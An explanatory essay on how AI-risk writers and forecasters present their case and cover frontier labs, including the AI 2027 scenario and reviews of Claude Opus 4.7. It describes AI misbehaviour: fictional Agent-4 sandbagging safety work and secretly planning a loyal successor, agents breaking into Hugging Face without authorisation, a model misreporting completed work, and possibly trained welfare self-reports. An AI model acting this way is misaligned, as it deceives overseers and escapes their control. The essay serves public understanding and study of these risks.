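Admirers of the series tend to describe it as news. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, the podcaster Nathan Labenz introduced the series' author as someone whose clear summaries help educated people keep up. But people also credit newsletters like this one with bringing the AI risk argument to new readers, which would require explaining it in terms outsiders could follow.

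*AI #181* contains pieces of that argument. Zuckerberg had proposed giving everyone a personal superintelligence to keep power balanced. Mowshowitz answered in one long sentence that people who kept control of their own affairs would lose out to people who handed theirs to an AI, so humanity would lose control even if every AI were obedient and nobody misused one. Later, a government official remarked that AI companies could innovate at a "comically fast speed" without crippling risks. Mowshowitz replied that building minds more capable than people without knowing how to align them was such a risk.

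The issue leaves out other steps in the argument. It never explains why most goals would give a system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. It comes closest in an extract from an opinion piece by Nate Soares, who recalls a scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, in which an AI working on a mathematics problem breaks out to get more resources. Mowshowitz also doesn't argue that such a system could defeat people who tried to stop it. Readers who already know the argument can supply these steps and will see why he finds the break-in at Hugging Face so alarming, but to others his conclusion will look like a strong opinion about a security breach.

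In the first issue, Mowshowitz warned that he would sometimes state his beliefs without explaining or defending them, and that people who wanted depth should look elsewhere. He wrote that smart people he knew had tried to explain the subject for decades, with mixed success at best.

Repetition makes up for some of this. A slightly fuller version of Mowshowitz's reply to Zuckerberg also appears in *Pick Your Poison*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a 2026 interview. There he argues that a 95% chance of solving alignment means at least a 5% chance of doom, and probably more, because obedient superintelligences competing for resources could still push people aside. In late November, Mowshowitz asked in *AI #196* (2026) how people could avoid handing power to very capable systems, and suggested that if they could not, perhaps they should not build them. A week later, he returned to the point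 in *AI #197* (2026), writing that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence without a good plan even for an aligned one.

Readers who stay for months therefore see the same few steps of the argument applied to many events, and some may piece it together, but someone who receives a single issue from a colleague cannot. Mowshowitz evidently knows this, because he wrote a separate, shorter account of the Hugging Face break-in for people new to the story and linked to it at the top of *AI #181*. He has also said that the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is much easier for newcomers than his own.

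More than two thirds of the items in *AI #181* are about something other than catastrophe, and the rest mainly report conclusions rather than arguments. The claim that roundups relay arguments rather than news is therefore mostly wrong about this series. The series gives readers who already know the argument about catastrophe new cases to test it against, and regularly exposes readers who came for other topics to the subject.

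### What readers gain and what it costs them

The roundup's most obvious benefit is breadth. A reader could learn in one sitting that researchers had used AI to create viruses unknown in nature and that chatbots were steering left-leaning Japanese voters towards the Communist Party, possibly because the country's mainstream media block AI companies from reading their sites. Few people who follow AI for work would otherwise have come across both at once. The gym booking and the attack on Hugging Face belong in the same issue because both involved agents doing what no one had authorised. Publications on fitness software or cybersecurity would be unlikely to connect them.

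Mowshowitz also publishes quickly. In *AI #181*, he covered DeepSeek's new model on the day of its release and concluded from its test score that it could not rival the best models. Such quick judgments can soon become outdated. In October 2026 he published a study of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Google announced a stronger model about two weeks after Argon appeared. Mowshowitz (2026) conceded in *AI #192* that this largely invalidated his work. He sometimes waits before giving a full account. When American agencies and technology companies jointly urged a switch to new forms of encryption in December, he told readers to take precautions but postponed his own full account until the situation was clearer.

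A long weekly series also gives its author a record of what people said before. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, as its safety framework required, Mowshowitz praised the decision as costly and right. He then compared it with how all the labs have treated their frameworks. He wrote that labs present them as commitments, later point out that they can change them, and drop a commitment once it seems unnecessary, so they really decide based on what feels prudent at the time. He added that those decisions had been acceptable so far. In the same issue he reprinted optimistic remarks about alignment that Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had made earlier in the year. A reporter who covers each announcement separately has fewer chances to make such comparisons, and an AI company has little reason to make them for its customers.

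The format's drawbacks mostly affect newcomers. Issues are long and full of shorthand, such as RSP for a lab's safety framework, RSI for AI that improves itself, and "ASI-pilled" for someone who takes superintelligence seriously. Readers also need to know some of the linked documents already to follow the discussion. Mowshowitz attacks a post by Cowen for several paragraphs before it becomes clear that Cowen had asked people worried about AI to estimate its costs over the next few years. Readers who do not follow the link learn Cowen's position only from an opponent. When excerpts are long enough to save readers a click, readers are also less likely to check whether Mowshowitz has left something out.

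The roundup also depends on Mowshowitz alone. He decides what counts as news, which replies to quote and which topics to postpone, and readers cannot see what he passed over. He cannot easily take time off. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) told readers he had queued up posts to appear during a short holiday in November 2026. By the time he got back, Claude and an Anthropic mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The following week, in *AI #197*, he reported that he was working seven days a week again and was still behind.

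## The explanatory essay and the scenario

For newcomers who want the steps that Mowshowitz's roundup skips, these writers offer two longer forms, the explanatory essay and the scenario. An explanatory essay builds an argument from the start. Its writer has to state each premise, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. A scenario is a dated, concrete story of how events might unfold, offered as a forecast or a warning. Its premises become events, which are easier to picture and retell, but readers can follow the plot without noticing how many assumptions it needs.

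### Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"

By 2021, researchers at Open Philanthropy had written long technical reports on when advanced AI might arrive and what it would do to economic growth. Holden Karnofsky thought that an interested layperson would struggle to follow them and that nobody had shown how they fitted together. On 30 June, Karnofsky (2021), in *"Most important century" series*, announced eleven posts on Cold Takes that would do so. He claimed almost no originality, crediting years of discussion with effective altruists and rationalists and naming Bostrom and Yudkowsky as influences. His claims run in this order:

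1. People will probably spread through the galaxy eventually, and no other species seems to have done so. Anyone alive today therefore lives at an extraordinary time, even if the expansion is 100,000 years away.
2. The long-run future could be deeply unfamiliar. It might belong to "digital people", conscious minds that run as software and can be copied, in a civilisation that lasts for billions of years and could be wonderful or terrible.
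3. Today's economic growth cannot last. At 2% a year, the economy would grow about 10⁸⁶-fold in 10,000 years, and the galaxy has fewer than about 10⁷⁰ atoms. People should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse.
4. AI that automates science and technology, which he calls PASTA, could cause the explosion.
5. Such AI will probably arrive this century. He gave it more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.
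6. No expert consensus supports or contradicts these claims, because no field of experts studies them. That is a poor reason to ignore them.
7. Society is not ready. Since many actions could make things worse, he issued a "Call to Vigilance" rather than a call to action.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about explosive growth. Karnofsky argues that for most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. *The "most important century" blog post series*, his summary, illustrates this with eight units of food and eight ideas, each of which raises the food supply by half. That gives 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units, enough for 205 people with 205 ideas. The loop broke about two centuries ago, when greater wealth stopped leading to larger populations. AI could restore it, because money would buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

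Karnofsky's dates rest mainly on a method called "biological anchors", which estimates how much computing it would take to train a model comparable to a human brain and when developers could afford it. He was condensing a much longer report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra.

He assumes no knowledge of AI or of LessWrong, and he tested drafts on readers who told him what made no sense. But he expects patience. The audio version lasts four hours, and AI becomes the main subject only in the fifth post, after posts about the galaxy and digital people. Readers also have to accept that a simple model of growth can describe an economy unlike any so far.

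The series is thinnest on why AI would harm anyone. In the summary, Karnofsky warns that things could "go sideways" if PASTA systems pursued aims incompatible with people's, but he doesn't explain how they would acquire such aims. In *Cold Takes on AI*, a guide to his posts, he connects the series to risk by arguing that if the long-run future could come soon, people cannot put off the stranger dangers until they have dealt with the familiar ones. He covered how AI could become dangerous in separate posts, including a guest essay by Cotra on why alignment could be hard and his own June 2022 post on how AI could defeat all of humanity combined. Someone who read only the series would learn why AI matters so much but little of the argument about wrong goals and shutdown.

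A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained in *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important century* that Karnofsky promised rigour but made vague, shifting claims in a sensational style. The complaint is partly fair, since "most important" has no exact test and most of the support for the posts' claims is in the reports. But the probabilities he attaches to dates are specific enough that they could turn out to be wrong.

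At least one outsider came to the subject this way. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's roadmap, a reader recalled hearing about the series on Ezra Klein's podcast before they knew of LessWrong. The reader had expected AI to be a long way off and only moderately important, but changed their mind and became an alignment researcher, partly because of the posts.

### Essays for other audiences

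Kelsey Piper wrote her Vox explainer of December 2018, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, for people who would not spend four hours reading. It is a series of questions and answers, with a sceptical reader's objections in the headings, such as why nobody could simply switch the computer off. Her central example is a system that has to estimate a number with high confidence. More computing hardware would increase its confidence, and killing everyone would free all the hardware in the world. This briefly illustrates what philosophers call instrumental convergence. Readers may reply that no one would build such a single-minded machine, and a short explainer has little room to answer them. Piper covers the steps that Karnofsky's series skips but says far less about economic growth and dates.

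Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's alignment team until the company fired him, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The 165-page essay addresses people in technology and national security, and it forecasts AI progress by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used for the best models grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms added another half. Together, these amount to a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He argued that models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student between 2019 and 2023, so a similar jump could produce AGI by 2027. Millions of copies could then do AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year.

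Up to this point Aschenbrenner's case resembles Karnofsky's with much earlier dates, but he draws a different conclusion. He considers controlling superintelligence an unsolved but solvable problem, and worries at least as much that China will steal the technology or build it first. He therefore wants secure laboratories, American data centres and eventually a government project, whereas many people who accept the AI risk argument want companies to stop. An investor could also read the essay as a forecast of demand for chips and electricity, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. He launched the essay with a long interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and *AI 2027* launched the same way ten months later.

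### The story of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, turned similar expectations into a month-by-month story. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Scott Alexander. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, Kokotajlo had correctly predicted models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. He had also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

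They began in the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They tested the plot partly through about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments. More than 100 people commented. Separate research papers set out their forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals and the speed of progress.

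The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its models to speed up AI research, and by early 2026 it makes progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the company's Agent-2 model. In March, Agent-3 surpasses the best human coders, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Overall progress on algorithms is only four times as fast as without AI, because coding is just one part of research. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and its copies make a year's progress every week.

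Agent-4 also has the wrong goals. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks, but rewarded honesty only where graders could check it. It comes to care about succeeding and advancing research, treats everything else as an annoying constraint, and secretly plans a successor loyal to itself. Its overseers become suspicious when they add random noise to the model and its safety work improves, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

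In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins officials' trust through excellent advice and ordinary lobbying, makes a pact with the Chinese AI and eventually wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Researchers cut the link between Agent-4's copies, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. They then build models that have to reason in readable English. People survive, but a small group of executives and officials holds enormous power.

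The authors wrote the race ending first because they thought it was more plausible. The other ending was their best guess at how people might stay in control, and they didn't recommend either one.

Unlike Karnofsky's series and the weekly roundup, *AI 2027* includes every step of the AI risk argument. It presents the steps as events in a story and puts most of the reasons for them in expandable boxes beside the text. In one box, *AI 2027* says that researchers disagree about what goals early AGIs would have. In another, it says that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be considerably more optimistic. The plot therefore depends on a technical guess that these systems won't reason that way, which few summaries mention.

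The pace of AI progress in the scenario drew the most detailed criticism. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, pointed out that the scenario has AI doing about a century of unaided research in roughly a year, a speed-up of about 250 times. He cited Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that cannot go faster limit the whole. If even 1% of the work stayed at its old pace, the total could never speed up more than 100-fold. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that an AI better than every human researcher leaves no tasks that only people can do. He conceded that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. The disagreement is about how far better judgement in choosing experiments can make up for that shortage, and nobody had observed a system good enough to settle it.

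### Alexander's rewriting and the launch

Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer in October 2024 and rewrote the team's drafts in a more engaging style. His co-authors told readers that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours." In *Introducing AI 2027*, his post on Astral Codex Ten, he took no credit for the forecast or for most of the writing. He and Kokotajlo explained the scenario on Patel's podcast, and in the post Alexander compared his role in the interview to that of a Hollywood actor brought along to get people to listen to a famine expert. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, designed the website. Forecasters did the research, and an essayist, a podcaster and a web team from the same circle presented it in a form that strangers would read.

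*AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, reported that almost a million people had visited the site and 166,000 had watched the interview within a few weeks. Both figures are the team's own, and a visit may last a few seconds. Alexander later said in *AI Futures Blogging and AMA* that he had written or co-written the post. Kokotajlo also appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, whose audience overlaps little with LessWrong's. Rodriguez and Cox said in their introduction to a later interview with Kokotajlo that millions of people had read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance.

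One YouTube host went through the story page by page, withheld his opinion and drew 575 comments. The presenter of the YouTube channel AI Explained summarised it and objected that excellent test scores would not quickly lead to reliable work, partly because specialist companies hold data that the models would need. On their podcast Risky Business, Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova used their experience of poker to argue about whether an AI could manipulate people. The authors replied that their forecast did not depend on such manipulation.

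Chinese versions made more changes. Less than a day after the launch, the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) published an article that also ran on Sina Finance and The Paper, two large news sites. Its headline described a "doomsday timeline" in which superintelligence takes over in 2027 and humans become NPCs, the background characters of a video game. The article's timeline kept the AI milestones but left out everything about China, including the theft. Several writers repeated the article's mistake of giving the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71, so they were probably copying one another.

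A user of the video site Bilibili posted only the first 46 minutes of Patel's three-hour interview, leaving out the discussions of China and misalignment. A blogger who labelled the scenario science fiction kept the sensitive parts, but the post had only 24 views after two weeks. It is unclear whether officials, editors or cautious authors made the cuts. The scenario itself remained accessible in China, and a discussion of it on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had 155,480 views. Many commenters there objected to China's role as the antagonist, so they had evidently found the full version.

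### What the date meant

Many readers took the year in the title as the forecast. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, or *mode*, but their *medians*, the dates by which each thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is a 75% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027.

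The authors said the gap also arises because a story leaves out any interruption that is unlikely on its own, such as a market crash, a war over Taiwan or public unrest. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A scenario made of the most likely event at each step will therefore usually run faster than reality.

Alexander acknowledged this on the first day. Under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", he wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AIs doing AI research start to speed up their own progress, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Other team members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of the futures they expected. They kept the date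 because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would be annoying.

The website was less clear. Its introduction called the scenario the authors' best guess, and a box described the AIs' progress during 2027 as roughly the authors' median guess, apparently referring to its pace rather than its date. Xinzhiyuan's headline treated 2027 as the forecast. Most sceptics who offered the team bets wanted to bet on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. One of them, Diego Basch, staked $100 that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028, a bet he could win even if the authors' medians were right.

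On 22 November 2025, the authors added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. By then the scenario had been circulating for more than seven months, and people who had read it in April were unlikely to see the note. Alexander's post had already given the correct information, but the authors chose a title that suggested otherwise, so they bear some of the blame for the misreading.

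### Grading and revising the forecast

In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, they had expected agents in mid-2025 to solve 85% of a standard set of programming problems, but the best published scores that August were about 75%. The gap between the leading American companies was up to two months, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

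The worst result was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up its users' work. The AI Futures Project explained in replies to comments on the grading post that its starting estimate had been too high. After *AI 2027* came out, the evaluator METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 23 months between publication and the superhuman coder would become about 35, moving that milestone from March 2027 to March 2028. This calculation is crude because the story assumes that progress accelerates.

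The forecasts moved in both directions. An "automated coder" in the table is an AI that a company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that the company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Most likely year 2027. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion is 2028; Lifland's for a superhuman coder is 2030 |
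| July 2025 | A revised model moves the median for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half |
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |

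Some of the early changes in the forecast dates reflected weak methods. A critic, Peter Johnson, had shown that one of the original models assumed such strong acceleration that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The forecasters admitted that they had built that part quickly, though they relied more on a second model. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on uplift and AI companies' revenue, because nobody knew how long a task an AI would have to complete before it could replace a programmer.

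The sharpest change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR had estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the *current* acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That was five months ahead of *AI 2027*'s schedule. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

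The team then extended several trends, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027. One based on employees' own reports of uplift pointed to mid-2028, and the full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The team also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Much of the change rests on one investigation of one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution could therefore be from about 1.2 to 2.6. The evidence for faster progress is strong, but the size of AI's contribution is much less certain.

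Xinzhiyuan also covered this update, far more carefully than the original. Its article on the portal 凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind: a superhuman AI researcher may arrive next year"), kept the forecast's condition that developers do not slow down. It stressed that the 80% was a guess and noted that METR had removed some supporting evidence from the public version of its report. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, presented the forecast alongside those of Patel and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and included a section for sceptics.

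By then the group was also campaigning. In July 2026, it had published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Larsen told Axios for *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the transition over perhaps a decade instead of one year. In 2025 the group had described *AI 2027* as a prediction, not advice. The November update called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so readers now have to judge both a forecast and a political demand from the same people.

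### Matt Shumer's larger audience

In February 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, that reportedly drew more than 80 million views. That is about eighty times the number of early visitors to *AI 2027*, although a view on a social network may mean only that the post appeared on someone's screen. Shumer compared the present to February 2020, when most people had not yet noticed Covid. He wrote that the newest models made intelligent decisions, seemed to show judgement and taste, and were helping to build their successors.

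Shumer thus kept the first step of the AI risk argument, that companies are building ever more capable systems that act on their own. He also kept the feedback loop in AI research that is central to both Aschenbrenner's essay and *AI 2027*. He mentioned only briefly, near the end, that AI might behave in ways its makers cannot control. He did not explain why a system would seek resources or resist shutdown, or how it could overcome human opposition. He wrote mainly about jobs, and he told CNBC that his core message was that workers should start using AI tools to understand what was coming.

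Paulo Carvão wrote in Forbes that parts of the essay read like a sales pitch, since Shumer urged readers to pay for the best models as insurance against becoming obsolete. The Guardian's reporters recalled that he had once wrongly announced a model as the world's top open-source model. Karnofsky had asked his readers to be vigilant and to avoid rushing into action. Shumer gave a far larger audience something to do immediately, but his advice was about the risk of losing a job to AI and would do nothing to keep AI under human control.

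## How they cover the frontier labs

*AI 2027* used an invented company, OpenBrain, but most of these writers' regular work concerns real ones, especially frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. In model reviews, the writers check a lab's claims about a new release against the lab's own data and users' experience. In policy audits, they compare what a lab once promised with its later policies and conduct. In incident accounts, they piece together something that went wrong. Reviews and audits suit people who read long documents closely, while incident accounts suit reporters, who can get insiders to talk.

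### Reviewing a model: Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 with a 232-page system card. Mowshowitz reviewed it in three posts, on 20, 21 and 22 April. They cover the card's safety findings, then the model's abilities and users' reactions, and finally model welfare (whether an AI system has interests of its own and how well it fares).

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz goes through the first six sections of the card in order, skipping much that matches earlier models. The most important disclosure he picks out is a training error, which he calls a big deal. Opus 4.7 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and researchers read that text for signs of deception. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever looks good, and the text becomes poorer evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic reported that it had accidentally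 trained on the reasoning in this way in 7.8% of episodes, and that the same error had affected three earlier models.

He also looks at how Anthropic checked its own work by asking Claude Mythos, a stronger model it had not released to the public, to review the summary of its alignment findings. Its review called the summary fair, if a little mild in places. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had asked whether the summary matched its internal investigations, not whether those investigations had reached the right answer. To test how much Mythos's approval means, he backs a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris to give it deliberately distorted summaries and see whether its verdict changes.

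Mowshowitz sometimes objects that Anthropic is too cautious. The company faulted Opus 4.7 for listing the foods with the most protein per calorie for a user who had earlier described unhealthy dieting. Mowshowitz had looked for such a list himself, and thought it silly to withhold something anyone can find with a search engine. He doesn't address Anthropic's reason for concern, which was that the model knew this user's history.

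*Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Mowshowitz's post on the model's abilities, presents test scores alongside dozens of comments from users. At launch, Anthropic had called the model "substantially better at following instructions", but many users found the opposite. One of the newsletter's readers described agreeing on a design with the model, which then built a different one and reported that it had done what he asked. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because Anthropic had also warned that the model took instructions literally and that old prompts might produce unexpected results. Mowshowitz mostly sided with the model. He suspected that it did badly on tasks it had no reason to find worthwhile, and advised people who disliked this to go back to Opus 4.6.

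Remarks like these can show that a fault exists, but not how common it is, since people post when they are delighted or furious. Some early complaints were also about bugs that Anthropic soon fixed. Tests that other people can repeat are better evidence. Kelsey Piper gives each new model about 1,000 words of her unpublished writing and asks who wrote them. Opus 4.7 was the first to answer correctly, and it did so in all five tries when she used the developer interface with maximum reasoning. The passage was a heist scene, unlike anything she has published. Other writers then got the same result with their own work. Piper concluded that people with a lot of writing online should no longer expect to stay anonymous, a consequence Anthropic did not mention at the launch.

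Mowshowitz also draws on other people's checks of documents. For changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, he relied on Simon Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). Willison, an independent software developer, had used Anthropic's published prompts to build a history of every change.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) came out on the day of the release and takes about two minutes to read. It leads with Anthropic's admission that the new model is weaker than Mythos, and much of the rest quotes the company. But it also covers weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, including one from a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. Some users suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects, and the article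 includes the company's denial that this was the reason for any change it had made.

| Subject | Anthropic's announcement | Axios | Mowshowitz's three posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than Mythos | Yes | Yes, as the main point | Yes |
| Following instructions | "Substantially better" | No | The claim, with many complaints |
| Training error affecting written reasoning | No | No | 7.8% of episodes |
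| Finding items in very long texts | Not in the text | No | One score fell from 91.9% to 59.2% |
| Cost | Same price per token, but up to 35% more tokens for the same text | No | The price, without the warning about tokens |
| Complaints that Opus 4.6 had got worse | No | Yes, with Anthropic's denial | One user's passing remark |
| Model welfare | No | No | A whole post |

Anthropic charges by the token, a piece of text, so the warning that Mowshowitz left out could affect a customer's bill. A commenter under his second post noted that Opus 4.7 scored 75.8% on one reasoning test at $7.43 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% at $1.52. Someone choosing a model for a business would have needed to read the announcement and the comments as well as the review.

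### "Broadly settled"

Anthropic concluded in the Opus 4.7 system card that the model "presents as broadly settled with respect to its own circumstances". The model had rated those circumstances at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 4 for Mythos and lower scores for all earlier models. Anthropic heavily qualified this conclusion. The higher score came partly from answers in which the model turned questions about its own welfare into questions about users or safety, and the company could not tell whether those answers reflected equanimity or a trained habit of setting its own interests aside.

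In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that this doubt should have been the main finding. He thinks the model probably learned to give approved answers, even if nobody trained it to. Anthropic publishes its welfare scores, calls higher ones improvements, and has told earlier models how to discuss their situation. Later models learn from text that includes this, so they can pick up which answers the company prefers. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies how models behave, compares Anthropic to a school that starts surveying its pupils' mental health, where unhappy pupils soon learn to smile and write what the teachers want to read.

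The best evidence for Mowshowitz's claim that Opus 4.7's self-reports are unreliable is their wording. Users found that the model answered questions about its memory and identity in phrases very close to those in an Anthropic system prompt from the year before. Mowshowitz's other arguments are weaker. Anthropic had asked each question in a neutral form and in a pushy, positive form, and found little difference in the model's internal signs of emotion. He thought this suspicious because the pushy version would have made him furious, but that assumes a model would react as he does. He also asked Opus 4.7, which agreed with him but warned that it might be telling him what he wanted to hear. Its agreement is poor support because it is also a self-report.

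A LessWrong reader asked Mowshowitz how he would explain the model's positive internal signs, which should be harder to fake than its answers. Those signs count against his main theory, that the model was mostly lying. They fit better with another possibility he had left open, that the model really is in a more positive state during tests than elsewhere.

The same disagreement came up in July, when Anthropic released Opus 5. Anthropic described the model's view of its circumstances as stable and mildly positive, and reported that its most frequent concern was whether its self-reports could be trusted. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz accepted that it had the best welfare and alignment results of any recent model but suspected that it was mainly the best at taking tests. If good scores only indicate skill at tests, no score could reassure him, but in April he had named other things that might,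 including assessments by outsiders and costly action by Anthropic on the models' behalf, such as keeping old ones available.

### Auditing a promise: Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Earlier versions, dating from 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports (Anthropic, 2026).

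Most news coverage presented version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a retreat. Mowshowitz thought The Wall Street Journal's headline, that Anthropic had dialled back its safety commitments, left a lot out but wasn't wrong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 1 April, he tried to establish exactly which promise the company had broken.

Mowshowitz began with clause 7.1.7 of the old policy, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. The company would still have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. On his reading, Anthropic is now also willing to cross a threshold first, unless its rivals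 have explicitly committed to hold back, even if this adds a good deal of risk. He therefore rejected the defence that the policy was a living document that had developed naturally.

He then compared the text with what Anthropic's staff had said about it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, set up a prediction market on whether they would, and by April the market's estimate was about zero. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had benefited enormously from letting senior employees give the impression that a pause was a real possibility.

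Mowshowitz also raised an older grievance, that many people, including him, had believed Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had made major life decisions because of it. Anthropic then pushed the frontier forward and said it had never promised not to. This is weaker evidence than the clause, because the belief had passed from person to person and Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic may never have strictly made that promise.

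Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, had argued for the new version on the grounds that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding rules wisely, so a company that makes them may regret them. Mowshowitz accepts that dropping a bad commitment can be right, and he thanked Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to act on it. But he thinks a company should still face consequences for breaking its word, since only fear of public anger gave the commitments any force. He promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Two days later, he judged version 3.0 as a new document in a separate post, which kept the question of trust apart from the policy's merits.

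Commenters on LessWrong challenged another part of Mowshowitz's argument. He had credited people who predicted that the commitments would not hold, and Yudkowsky was claiming some of that credit. One reader searched for a written prediction by Yudkowsky about the policy and found none. Another recalled hearing him make several predictions about it in front of about 30 people at a 2024 conference. The first reader thought Mowshowitz's own prediction was better documented, because he had bet "no" on Habryka's market.

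Audits of this kind can depend on a single word. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 to match an earlier promise to write sabotage risk reports for "all future frontier models exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. On its policy page the same day, Anthropic (2026) described the promise as covering models "clearly exceeding" those capabilities. A slightly better model would need a report under the first wording but arguably not under the second.

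### Following an incident: the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had done it during a cybersecurity test.

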